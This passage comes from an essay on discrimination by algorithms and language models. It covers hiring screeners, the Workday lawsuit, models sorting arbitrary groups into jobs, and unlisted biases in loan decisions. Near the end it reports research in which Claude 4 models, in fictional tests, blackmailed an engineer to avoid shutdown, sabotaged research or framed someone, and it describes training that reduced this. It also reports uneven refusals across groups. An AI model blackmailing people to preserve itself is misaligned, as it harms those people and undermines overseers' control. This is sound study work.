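For a long time, the evidence on repeated rejection was mostly theoretical. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, which screened applicants for 156 employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022.

The company has applicants play online games that measure things such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, it trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least fifty of the client's current employees from that of random people in the company's database. An applicant who scores below 0.5 is marked "do not recommend", and a human is then unlikely to look at the application. The same gameplay counts for every position the person applies to in the next 330 days. People who play differently from a firm's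 current staff are a good real example of an algorithmic group.

The study first shows how much an audit's result depends on which groups the auditor checks. Under an American rule of thumb, each group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's rate. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which meets the rule. When the researchers checked each position separately, 10.6% of positions showed a statistically significant failure for Black applicants, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions.

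The researchers then counted the people whom the software rejected for every position they applied to. They did not need to know what those people had in common, which is the appeal of Zeiser's proposal.

| Positions applied to | Applicants | Share with no recommendation | Expected share if each position independently rejected 41.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35,712 | 10% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 522 | 4% | 0.02% |

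The last column is a rough calculation from the average rejection rate. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a better baseline from each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed rates still exceeded it. Because 84% of applicants applied to just one position, the figure for ten positions represents only about 21 people, and the figure for four is more reliable.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. Applicants in that experiment were rejected by every firm they applied to about as often as they would have been if the firms had decided independently. This suggests that a shared vendor makes a difference, but the comparison is imperfect. The economists designed their fictitious applicants to be roughly equally appealing, whereas real applicants vary in ability, so several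 good screeners would tend to reject the same weak ones. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of how good the applicants or the models were.

In a simulation, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models. At least 52 models recommended each of them, so by the software's own standard everyone in the sample was suitable for something. But people can't apply everywhere. When applicants were limited to positions connected with the ones they had actually chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

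### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023. He claims that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He also alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). A federal judge has allowed the claims under California law to go ahead (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

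Mobley was rejected more than 100 times through one company's software, which is the kind of experience Creel and Hellman describe, but his case has to rest on listed attributes. His lawyers propose classes based on race, sex, age and disability. If the software had rejected someone just as often because of how they typed, that person would have no comparable claim under discrimination law. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar point about regulators, whose powers to investigate may not cover repeated rejections that aren't tied to a protected attribute.

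A hundred rejections alone don't show that a shared system was at fault. If employers independently reject 98% of applicants, about 13 in 100 people who apply for 100 jobs will get none of them. If employers reject 95%, fewer than 1 in 100 will. So we would need to know how selective the employers were and whether the software scored the applications.

Workday disputes this. On 10 November 2026 it asked the court to refuse class certification and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored or ranked the overwhelming majority of them. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data didn't include it, and that employers, not Workday, decided whom to reject.

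Workday says that two different companies built the three features at issue, trained them on different data, and left each customer to switch them on and configure them. If so, one applicant may have faced several different screeners. That would make rejection everywhere less likely than with a single shared tool, but it wouldn't rule out a common cause. Pymetrics's models also differed from one another, and their results still matched more often than chance would predict.

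Workday also says that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features as from the nearly 500 that hadn't. Comparing these two groups is a sensible way to look for the software's effect. But if most employers reject nearly everyone, the outcomes will look similar even if the software does some harm, and detecting a difference would take a lot of data.

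These are one side's arguments, and the judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Whatever she decides, someone in Mobley's position needs records that track one applicant across employers and show which decisions the software influenced. Bommasani and colleagues could count repeated rejections because pymetrics gave them records of its recommendations across employers. Most applicants have only rejection emails, which don't show whether a hundred employers rejected them independently or the same program screened them out each time.

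## Whether a meaningless category can become a disadvantaged group

A person with a hundred rejection emails can show that they are rejected repeatedly, but not that everyone in some category is. Some of the positions described so far require evidence about the category. Defenders of the salience condition call unfavourable treatment discrimination only if membership matters in many settings, and Zeiser wants evidence that a group is systematically disadvantaged. Waiting for this evidence is sensible if meaningless categories stay meaningless, but if a model's own decisions can turn an arbitrary label into a ranked group, people will already have lost jobs or loans by the time the group meets either requirement. Eidelson's and Wachter's accounts avoid this delay because they focus on how a decision treats a person, whether or not a recognisable group exists yet.

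### Favouring a group for no reason

In 1971, the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and three colleagues sorted schoolboys into groups on trivial grounds, such as which of two abstract painters they supposedly preferred. Each boy then divided money between two others, knowing only their numbers and groups. The boys tended to favour their own group, even though they couldn't keep any of the money they divided. Psychologists call these *minimal groups*, meaning groups made by assigning arbitrary labels that carry no other information. Lee (2026), in *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, notes that researchers have since replicated the result across cultures and ages.

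Tajfel's boys belonged to the groups they favoured, but the bank's model belongs to neither the night applicants nor the day applicants, so loyalty wouldn't explain how it treats them. It could still come to favour one group by learning from its own decisions.

### Hiring for Toma City

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models play a game that psychologists had designed for people. The model plays a hiring consultant in the fictional Toma City, whose residents come from four ancestral villages called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, one applicant from each village competes for a single job. The model picks an applicant, learns whether the hire was a good fit, and earns a point if it was.

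The 20 jobs fall into four classes, according to how competent and warm people think the workers are. Doctors rate high on both and janitors low on both. Lawyers seem competent but less warm, and childcare aides seem warm but less competent. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success at every job, whatever their village, but nobody tells the model this.

To measure how far a player sorted the villages into different kinds of work, the researchers used a *stratification index*. For one village it is

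2 − H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p

and p is the share of the village's hires that went to each class of job. H is the entropy of those shares, which is highest when they are equal. A village whose hires are spread evenly over the four classes scores 0, one with half its hires in each of two classes scores 1, and one confined to a single class scores 2. The researchers averaged the scores over the villages and over 30 games for each model and style of prompt.

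| Who chose the applicants | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B, reasoning before it answered | 0.89 |
| Average of the most advanced models tested | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random choice would usually score above zero, because 40 hires rarely split evenly. People sorted the villages far more than chance would, and afterwards rated some villages as more competent or caring than others. Most of the advanced models sorted the villages more than people did.

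The models probably weren't matching jobs to village names, for example by deciding that "Tufa" sounded like a doctor's name. A village that got the best jobs in one game often got different ones in the next, about as unpredictably as with human players. Wu and colleagues also had models fill single vacancies with no earlier rounds to learn from. When they pooled 400 such choices for each model, the index was below the 0.25 baseline every time. But that baseline comes from games of 40 choices, and chance produces less unevenness in 400, so a few models may have started with slight preferences. Claude Sonnet 4 is the most likely to have had them, since its direct answers also followed the most consistent pattern across games.

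Newer and larger models sorted more than older and smaller ones in every family tested. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. But the newer models do better on BBQ, a standard test for stereotypes in answers to single questions, so a developer who relied on that test would think the problem was shrinking.

### Learning too little about everyone else

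Wu and colleagues explain the sorting as a failure to explore. Suppose the model hires a Tufa as a doctor and the hire succeeds, as nine in ten do. Choosing another Tufa for the next medical job then looks safe, and each further success makes it look safer. The model never finds out that a Weki would have done as well. The explanation comes from research on people in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022). As the title suggests, individually sensible choices can produce a false picture of whole groups.

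This doesn't lower the model's score in Toma City. The success rate is 90% however the jobs are filled, so the model earns about 36 points out of 40 either way, and an employer who looked only at results would see no reason to worry.

Wu and colleagues also ran a version in which each village really was best at one class of job, with success rates from 75% to 90%. Afterwards, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best village for a job only 26.3% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Doubling the number of rounds didn't help. This is weaker evidence of bad judgment than it seems, because forty rounds spread over 16 combinations of village and job class allow two or three trials of each, too few to tell 75% from 90%. But such limited evidence also gave the models no reason to sort the villages.

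The same explanation suggests how a bank could create a disadvantaged group by accident, although Wu and colleagues didn't study lending. Suppose night and day applicants each have a 5% chance of defaulting, and the bank begins by lending to 20 people who applied at night. There is about an 8% chance that three or more of them will default. If the bank then refuses night applicants, it will have no new night loans to correct its mistake. If nobody defaults, the bank will keep lending and soon learn the true rate, so a mistake in the applicants' favor won't last. If the bank tracks 100 such meaningless categories, seven or eight of them will, on average, start this badly.

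A meaningless category can become a disadvantaged group only if the results of earlier decisions can affect later ones. The models in Toma City had every earlier round in the same conversation. A model that scores each loan application separately works without earlier results, so this could happen only if the bank retrained it on past loans or let it keep notes.

### What reduced the sorting

Asking the models to reason before they answered usually lowered the index, but the drop was often not statistically significant. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, had little effect for most models.

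Cutting every applicant's chance of success to 10% helped more, because failures pushed models to try other villages. Llama 4 Maverick's index fell to 0.31 when it reasoned first but stayed at 1.23 when it answered directly. Employers wouldn't want hires to fail that often, so the researchers also tried more realistic success rates, from 6% to 87% depending on the job. GPT-4o had been the fairest model at 10%, but its index rose back to 0.82 without reasoning and 0.60 with it.

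Giving the models more information about each person also helped. In another version, the model placed refugees from four small ethnic groups in Canadian cities. Adding each person's age and education lowered the index by an average of 0.70, while adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42. This is mildly encouraging for the midnight applicants, because their files contain incomes, debts and payment records, which give a model less reason to attribute a default to the hour they applied. But Claude and Gemini still had an index of around 0.7 with the extra facts, well above chance.

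General appeals to fairness had mixed results. The researchers added "Try to be fair in your decisions" to the instructions and, separately, told the model that the city valued diversity. Some models sorted less, but the index usually stayed well above chance. When a system prompt described the model as valuing equality and fairness, Claude Sonnet 4 refused to respond.

The most effective change was a bonus for variety. For each hire, the mayor paid an extra

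1 / (1 + n)

points, where n is the number of people from the same village whom the model had already hired for that class of job. The first Weki in a medical job earned a full extra point, the second half a point and the third a third. Nearly every model then spread the jobs more evenly than random choice would, although Gemini still sorted.

Wu and colleagues found that this bonus lowers the success rate when groups do suit different jobs, so a developer couldn't simply add it everywhere. Someone also has to choose which label the bonus tracks. That is easy in Toma City, where the village is all that distinguishes the applicants, but a bank with hundreds of facts on file would face the same problem as an auditor choosing which subgroups to check.

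The sorting continued when the researchers replaced the villages with "White", "Black", "Hispanic" and "Asian" and used jobs associated with racial stereotypes. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had indices between 1.21 and 1.52. This time the pattern was much the same in every game, which suggests that the models were mainly repeating existing stereotypes.

### Kappa and Tilon

In Lee's simulations, the models making the decisions were members of the groups. Each society had 20 agents, ten labelled Kappa and ten Tilon, and ran for 500 turns. Lee used six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model ran 20 times under each of three conditions, for a total of 360 simulations.

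On each turn, the program paired an agent with a random partner. The agent could compliment the partner, cooperate, stay neutral, gossip about someone else, criticise the partner or offer an alliance. The program then updated trust scores, which ranged from 0 to 1. A compliment, for example, raised each agent's trust in the other by 0.15, and a neutral reply left it unchanged.

When labels were hidden, agents' average trust in their own group and in the other group differed by less than 0.01 for every model. When labels were visible, agents trusted their own group more, by 0.014 for the model OLMo and up to 0.100 for Qwen3, and the gap was still growing at turn 500. In one pair of consecutive turns, a Kappa agent that trusted two partners equally greeted the Tilon partner politely and complimented the Kappa partner.

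Lee puts the gap between how agents treated their own group and the other group at 5 to 16 percentage points in the abstract, but at 6 to 30 in the results section. The 30 comes from Qwen3, whose agents stayed neutral 30.1 points more often with the other group. Their compliments and cooperation, counted separately, favoured their own group by 14.6 and 15.8 points, which may be where the abstract's 16 comes from. If we count friendly actions together, the gap was about 30 points for Qwen3, 12 to 14 for four other models and 6 for OLMo.

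A tally of the agents' actions wouldn't have revealed any of this. No model criticised or gossiped more when labels became visible, and for the Llama model no action's overall share changed by more than 0.6 points. The agents mostly did the same things as before but directed them at different agents. An auditor would have to record who received each action and know that Kappa and Tilon were groups worth comparing.

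In the runs with hidden labels, the prompt omitted the partner's group, so an agent had no way of favouring its own. The result confirms only that a decision-maker must be able to tell who is in a group before it can discriminate, which few people would dispute. A third condition, which limited agents to a few cooperative acts, didn't increase the bias. Lee warns that the trust scores depend on the simulation's rules, so they don't predict how much trust real systems would lose.

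### When giving costs something

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) questions whether the label itself causes the favouritism. Chen tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In the basic version, eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups divided points for ten rounds, each time between one member of their own group and one of the other. Each agent then made separate decisions under conditions that differed in one respect, such as whether it could see the labels or remember the earlier rounds.

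When agents couldn't keep any points, as in Tajfel's experiment, the label alone had a large effect. Among the twelve models that clearly responded to it, agents typically gave their own group about 6 more points out of 10. When agents could keep points for themselves, the difference fell to about 2. When they could also remember earlier rounds, the difference grew by 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, and agents also favoured strangers with the same label.

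To find out what agents were learning from those rounds, Chen replaced the real history with invented histories. The table shows how many more points, out of 10, agents gave their own group after each one.

| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had split evenly | The agent's group had favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
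| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

The agents were copying what they had seen. An agent with a built-in attachment to its group would not favour the other group just because its own had done so. Whether a meaningless label becomes a lasting basis for favouritism may therefore depend on the agents' early decisions. Without a supplied record of agents taking sides, GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions, so its societies never produced any favouritism to copy. The same model readily took sides when Chen gave it a record of other agents doing so.

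An individual's record could also outweigh the label. Chen gave agents a choice between a member of their own group who had been stingy to them and an outsider who had been generous. The 11 stronger OpenAI models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own group. The stronger models roughly met Eidelson's character condition, at least when they could see the record but not the labels. When the labels were shown, some mid-sized models shifted back towards favouring their own group.

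These results make it harder to assume that the trend in Toma City continues. The models Wu and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and some much newer ones showed almost no response to a bare label in Chen's tests. But the tasks differ in an important way, because an agent with ten points can give five to each side, whereas a consultant with one vacancy has to turn three villages away. Chen also found that rewording the prompt could remove the effect of history on some small and mid-sized models.

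### From separation to disadvantage

The societies that Lee and Chen describe are divided, but neither group is necessarily worse off. If ten Kappas favour Kappas and ten Tilons favour Tilons to the same degree, everybody gains from their own group what they lose from the other.

When one group is smaller, equal bias leaves it worse off. Suppose a society has nine Kappas and three Tilons, and agents are friendly on 80% of turns with their own group and 60% with the other. If partners are random, they are friendly to a Kappa about 75% of the time and to a Tilon about 64%. Unequal control over resources could also disadvantage a group, but it doesn't always. When Chen's groups began with unequal wealth that everyone could see, the poor group gained more than the rich one on 11 of 15 models, partly because rich agents favoured their own group less.

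In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) simulate 100 simple learners to study how individual bias becomes a collective pattern. The learners exchange opinions and come to trust those they agree with. Each has an arbitrary label, A or B, and some find a message more agreeable if it comes from a learner with their own label. Without this bias, the population still splits into two hostile camps, but the camps are unrelated to the labels. With enough biased learners, trust divides along the labels, and this can happen even when the two labeled groups hold much the same mix of opinions. Because the researchers build the bias into the learners, the simulation can't show that bias arises from nothing. It does suggest that developers can't predict how a population will behave by testing one agent, since the outcome also depends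 on how many of the others share the bias.

A single outsider makes all the decisions in Toma City, so if the Wekis end up as janitors, no Weki consultant is hiring Wekis as doctors to offset it. Across many games the villages take turns at the bottom, because each game starts afresh, but this doesn't help a Weki who lives in only one city. If every city used a consultant with the same memory, the villages would stop taking turns and the same people would be disadvantaged everywhere, as they are when employers share one screening tool.

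### How visible a group has to be

Toma City is the best evidence that waiting for salience means acting late. Forty decisions were enough to sort the villages, but village had mattered in only one setting, and Lippert-Rasmussen requires a salient group to matter in many. The kind of evidence Zeiser wants could be available sooner, because a record of who got which job would show the pattern within one game. But somebody would have to record each person's village, and people seldom keep statistics on a category they think is meaningless.

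Defenders of the salience condition can point out that all the decision-makers in these experiments had a stable name for each group. When Chen hid the labels and presented familiar agents under new names, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. The group bias that had seemed to last without labels was mostly agents recognising individuals. This fits Wachter's doubt that short-lived clusters could ever attract stigma.

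Still, people can share a label that the decision-maker sees and be far from a socially salient group. Nobody outside the bank treats the people in cluster 14 differently, but the label is in every file the model reads, and the villages had little more than a label. A defender of salience could reply that the cluster has become salient inside the bank. That seems fair, but protection would then begin only after the model had started treating the cluster as a group.

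How much cluster 14 should worry us therefore depends largely on how the bank uses its model. In these studies, jobs and points went to fictional applicants or other AI agents, and the files contained far less than a loan application does. A model that scores one detailed application and retains nothing afterward is very different from the consultant in Toma City. An agent that runs the loan desk for a year, records who defaulted and receives the same cluster numbers every day is much more like that consultant.

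## How far training on listed groups carries

A model that scores one application and keeps no notes still has habits from its training. It may have seen thousands of examples about race, sex and religion, but those examples fit all six principles, so we have to look at how trained models behave to find out which one it learned.

### Whom models refuse to insult

The easiest check compares groups already on the list. A model that has learned not to hold nationality against people should refuse to insult the French as readily as it refuses to insult Mexicans.

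Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, three models from 2024. They collected 800 templates for abusive requests, such as one for a blog post arguing that a group doesn't deserve good healthcare. They filled each template with 41 groups defined by gender, sexual orientation, religion or nationality, which made 32,800 requests. They then sorted the replies into refusals, compliance, and partial refusals, which fulfilled the request but added a disclaimer.

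| Trait | Refused most | Refused least |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians, French |
| Gender | Transgender men and women | Men, women |
| Religion | Jews | Taoists |

For sexual orientation, the models complied most often when the target was heterosexual people, but the group they protected most varied by model. GPT-4o showed no significant difference between genders. Every other combination of model and trait showed a gap.

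All 41 groups are defined by traits that most lists include, so these models weren't simply applying a list. Their refusals look more like protection for groups with a history of oppression, but that doesn't easily explain why all the models protected Taoists least, since Taoists are a small religious minority in the countries where the models' developers are based. A simpler explanation is that a model refuses when a request resembles abuse in its training data, and few people write abuse about Taoists in English.

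The results for combined groups fit this too. When Khorramrouz and Levy combined a group that models often protected with one they rarely protected, the models generally refused about as often as they did for the more protected group alone. One familiar cue seems to have been enough to prompt a refusal. A model that relies on such cues would have none for cluster 14, since nobody has ever written an insult about its members.

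These were all writing tasks, however, and a model that won't write an insult about Jews may still score a Jewish applicant's loan application unfairly.

### Finding traits that nobody listed

An audit for bias usually starts from a list of traits to check. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a procedure that starts from the applications instead. They used it on seven models, which decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans and admit students. It works like this:

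1. A program groups similar applications and picks 30 varied ones. A language model reads these and proposes traits that might sway a decision. It doesn't see any answers from the model under test.
2. A second language model writes two versions of each application, one with the trait and one without it or with its opposite. A third removes traits whose paired versions differ in other ways.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning each time.
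4. Another model checks whether that reasoning cites the trait as a reason. The researchers drop any trait that the model cites in more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed. They also drop traits that it often cites when reading the original applications.

For loans, the first step produced 256 proposals, and 152 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and faulty pairs. A trait that passes every step is an *unverbalized bias*, a factor that changes a model's decisions but is rarely cited in its written reasoning.

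The size of the effect is

(a − b) / n

where n is the number of pairs, a is the number approved only with the trait, and b is the number approved only without it. Suppose a model reads 1,000 pairs, approves 70 only in the formal version and approves 30 only in the casual one. The effect is 4 percentage points. If tone made no difference, those 100 changed decisions should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 70 to 30 would occur less than once in 10,000 tries.

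Testing many traits at the usual 5% threshold would produce false alarms, so the researchers divided the threshold by the number of traits tested. They also tried the procedure on a model they had secretly instructed to be biased. The procedure detected 34 of 40 hidden biases and got the direction right in all 34.

### Grammar and tone in loan applications

Three of the seven models, all from Google, approved more loans when the applicant wrote fluent English, and two of them also favoured a formal tone. The table shows these effects in percentage points, alongside the effect of presenting the applicant as a woman.

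| Model | Fluent English | Formal tone | Woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +3.5 | +3.3 | +2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +4.8 | +4.4 | Excluded because the model cited it |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +2.1 | None reported | +2.8 |

In one pair of loan applications, a dental hygienist called Li Wei earned $55,816, had a credit score of 584 and asked to borrow $3,064 for legal expenses. When the application had frequent grammatical errors, Gemma 3 12B rejected it because the credit score was too low. When the grammar was corrected, it noted the same low score but approved the loan, citing Li Wei's small debts and stable profession. The model gave the applicant's English as a reason in only 1% of the decisions that changed.

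In another pair of applications, Gemma 3 27B considered a man with an income of $197,930 who wanted $73,937 for a holiday. It rejected him when he wrote casually, calling the holiday a red flag, and approved him when he wrote formally. The comparison is imperfect because the formal version mentions his family and the casual extract doesn't. Across the 1,490 applications in that test, an effect of 4.4 percentage points means about 66 more approvals for the formal versions.

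Fluency can be a proxy for national origin, and the rules in *SHARD* name language as a proxy, so fluency isn't clearly an unlisted trait. A model that marks down Li Wei's grammar may have missed a proxy for a listed trait rather than failed to extend protection to a new group. Tone is a better test, though it probably varies with education and social class, which few lists include.

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" descriptively, for a systematic shift in decisions that a trait causes. They don't say that any of these effects is unfair, and they leave it to others to judge whether the trait is a legitimate reason. A lender might have a legitimate reason to consider writing errors, since customers at the German furniture shop who mistyped their email address defaulted far more often than others. But nobody had given Gemma any default figures for people who write badly, and it didn't give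 grammar as a reason that an applicant could dispute.

### The tilt towards women and minorities

The effects of listed traits all ran in the same direction. Across six of the seven models and all three tasks, 22 effects involving gender favoured women and 21 involving race or ethnicity favoured minorities, while none favoured men or the majority. The three effects reported for the seventh model, Grok 4.1 Fast, are not in this count but point the same way.

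These totals overstate the evidence because they often count the same thing more than once. In hiring, the researchers tested gender in six ways, such as by changing pronouns or first names, and Claude Sonnet 4 alone accounts for four of the 22. Still, no effect went the other way across models from several companies.

The two largest of these effects, at 6 points each, were QwQ-32B's preference for women in university admissions and Claude Sonnet 4's preference for minority applicants in lending. One loan application came from a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the file described him as Caucasian, Claude called the figure implausibly high for a janitor, suspected fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same figure a strong income and approved the loan.

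These models therefore hadn't learned to give the same work the same grade, which is the lesson of OpenAI's Mike and Maria example. A model that favours minority applicants is closer to following a principle based on historical disadvantage, even if nobody intended that.

### Whether training corrected only the listed traits

Both sets of results could come from how models are trained. The text they learn from contains prejudice against women, minorities and people who write badly, but developers train against only the first two kinds because their lists name race and sex. Gemma 3 12B fits this explanation well, since it favoured women and marked down clumsy English in the same task.

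Arcuschin and colleagues suggest the first half of this explanation. They hypothesise that safety training meant to prevent worse outcomes for marginalised groups may have overcorrected, but they offer no direct evidence. Extending the hypothesis to grammar and tone goes beyond what they suggest.

The main obstacle is that nobody measured these models before their safety training, so we don't know whether they used to favour men or whether their preference for formal writing was once larger. The researchers propose comparing a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the same model after further training. They also propose testing other jobs, because all their hiring tests used software engineering and a preference for women might not hold for nursing.

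The study compares Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B, which share a base model but had different later training. Each showed three unverbalized biases in lending, and both favoured minority applicants. But Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct also favoured formal writing, by 2.3 points, while QwQ-32B favoured women, by 2.2. Later training evidently can change which traits matter. Neither model is the base model itself, so we can't tell which preference existed before that training.

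The filter for unverbalized biases can also distort comparisons between traits, because it removes effects that the model often cites as reasons. In hiring, fluent English raised a candidate's chance of an interview by 21.5 points, far more than any effect in the main results, but the researchers excluded it because the model openly cited language in 79% of its responses. If developers also teach models not to give race or sex as a reason, effects of race and sex will pass the filter more easily than effects of grammar, and we can't use the remaining effects to judge which kind of trait matters more.

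The evidence also covers very few unlisted traits. The preference for formal writing disappeared in the hiring task, whereas the gender and race biases appeared in all three tasks. A third unlisted trait, fluency in Spanish, gave candidates a 4-point advantage with QwQ-32B. In a small follow-up on four other models, Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German had little effect. That suggests the models were responding partly to ethnicity, although none of these results was significant under the stricter statistical test.

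Finally, the procedure on its own can find only traits that the proposing model suggests, and that model was instructed to watch for protected attributes and incidental details. There is no reason to expect it to suggest cluster 14. But the procedure also accepts traits that people propose, so a researcher could add the hour of application. This would be an easy way to test how models treat the midnight applicants.

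The evidence for the explanation is only suggestive, but it does count against the more hopeful idea that models trained on listed traits had learned to ignore anything irrelevant to the decision. If they had, correcting Li Wei's grammar probably would not have got the loan approved.

All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. It may be getting harder to check this by reading their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Comparing models' decisions on paired applications would still work, because it doesn't require written reasoning.

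### Teaching cases and teaching reasons

If developers added grammar and tone to the list, the next audit would find something else missing from it. A better method would also work in cases the developers never thought of.

The best evidence on how far this training carries comes from a different kind of misconduct. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training this out of Claude Sonnet 4, then measured how often it blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

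| Extra training | Tokens | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also discusses its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because the model trained on roughly 10,000 examples of refusing the same sort of temptation, yet its misconduct fell by only a third. To get the examples with reasons, the researchers gave the model extra instructions as it wrote its responses, such as to consider its values and admit uncertainty, then deleted those instructions before training on the responses. *SHARD* removes its rules from the training data in much the same way, so a model can evidently learn a way of reasoning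 from text that never states the instruction behind it.

The advice examples in the last row resemble the test less. A user asks, for example, how to settle a copyright dispute, and the model only gives advice, whereas in the test it uses tools and acts for itself. Training on these examples worked as well as training on about 28 times as much material that resembled the test, and the model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on close copies of the test had improved the test result but not such audits, so a developer who trains a model on Mike and Maria and then checks it on the same pair may see a better result without better behaviour in other cases.

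Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AI systems behaving well. Together, these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

It isn't certain that the reasons caused the improvement. Late in the process of producing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and without that step the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%. But the rewriting may have made the responses clearer or more cautious as well as better reasoned. The researchers say they lack a full explanation for several of their findings.

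Other work from Anthropic is less encouraging. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on larger models. These findings are compatible, because training against a failure that someone can already measure may improve results on other measures of that failure without changing the model's character more broadly.

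In 2024, OpenAI tried another way of getting models beyond their training examples, which it called deliberative alignment. It trained models to recall the text of its safety rules and reason about them before answering. That would help with the midnight applicants only if something in the rules covered them.

Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text. In the case they studied, the model behaved like an AI in a science fiction story. They didn't study lending, but their explanation may apply to discrimination there too. A lending model might fall back on the common assumption that people who write well are responsible, which would explain why it could be careful about race and still mark down applicants for bad grammar.

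Everyone agrees that the model shouldn't blackmail the engineer, so training succeeds if the model applies that answer in more places, but there is no settled answer for the midnight applicants. A model that learned to object because people can't control a hidden rule might protect them, while one that learned to object because of a history of exclusion might let the deduction stand and confidently explain why these applicants don't qualify for protection. If training on reasons does carry further than training on cases, a badly chosen reason will also lead to mistakes in more situations.

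### An experiment with rival reasons

Researchers could measure how far training on a list carries by training a model on listed groups and testing it on invented ones. None of the studies above did this. The simulations with invented villages and labels tested models as released, with no further training. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) describes training that pushes a model to treat words for contrasting groups, such as "man" and "woman", as equally likely, but the words come from a fixed list of 159 groups in the 11 categories of an existing bias test. The experiment is simple enough that someone may already have run it, and one version would also show whether reasons matter.

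Start with one base model and make eight copies. All of them train on the same loan applications, involving the same seven listed traits, with the same correct decisions. They differ only in the explanation that follows each decision:

- One copy gets no explanation.
- Six copies each get the reason that one of the six principles would give. When a woman should receive the same score as a man, the closed-list copy learns that the rules name sex. The harm copy learns what a refusal would cost her, and the control copy learns that she could have done nothing to avoid it.
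- One copy gets an irrelevant explanation of the same length, perhaps about how the form is laid out. If this copy improves as much as the others, the reasons weren't responsible.

The training can include only cases on which all six principles agree, since otherwise some copies would learn a reason that contradicts the decision. That rules out OpenAI's "No white people" example, which is hard to explain with a principle based on historical disadvantage.

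The test then uses a group that none of the copies has met. Suppose the bank tells the model that applicants in "band K" default slightly more often. In the basic version, the bank announced a year ago that it considers the band, anyone can leave it easily, and other lenders ignore it. Nobody has an opinion about people in band K. The researchers submit pairs of applications that differ only in the band and measure the gap in approval rates. Then they change one fact at a time:

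| Change to the basic version | Copy whose gap should shrink most |
|---|---|
| People in the band have faced exclusion for generations | Resemblance |
| A manager says that such people are inferior | Demeaning treatment |
| Every lender uses the band, and people who are refused lose their homes | Harm |
| The bank has told nobody about the band | Control |
| The applicant has repaid every loan for ten years | Individual evidence |

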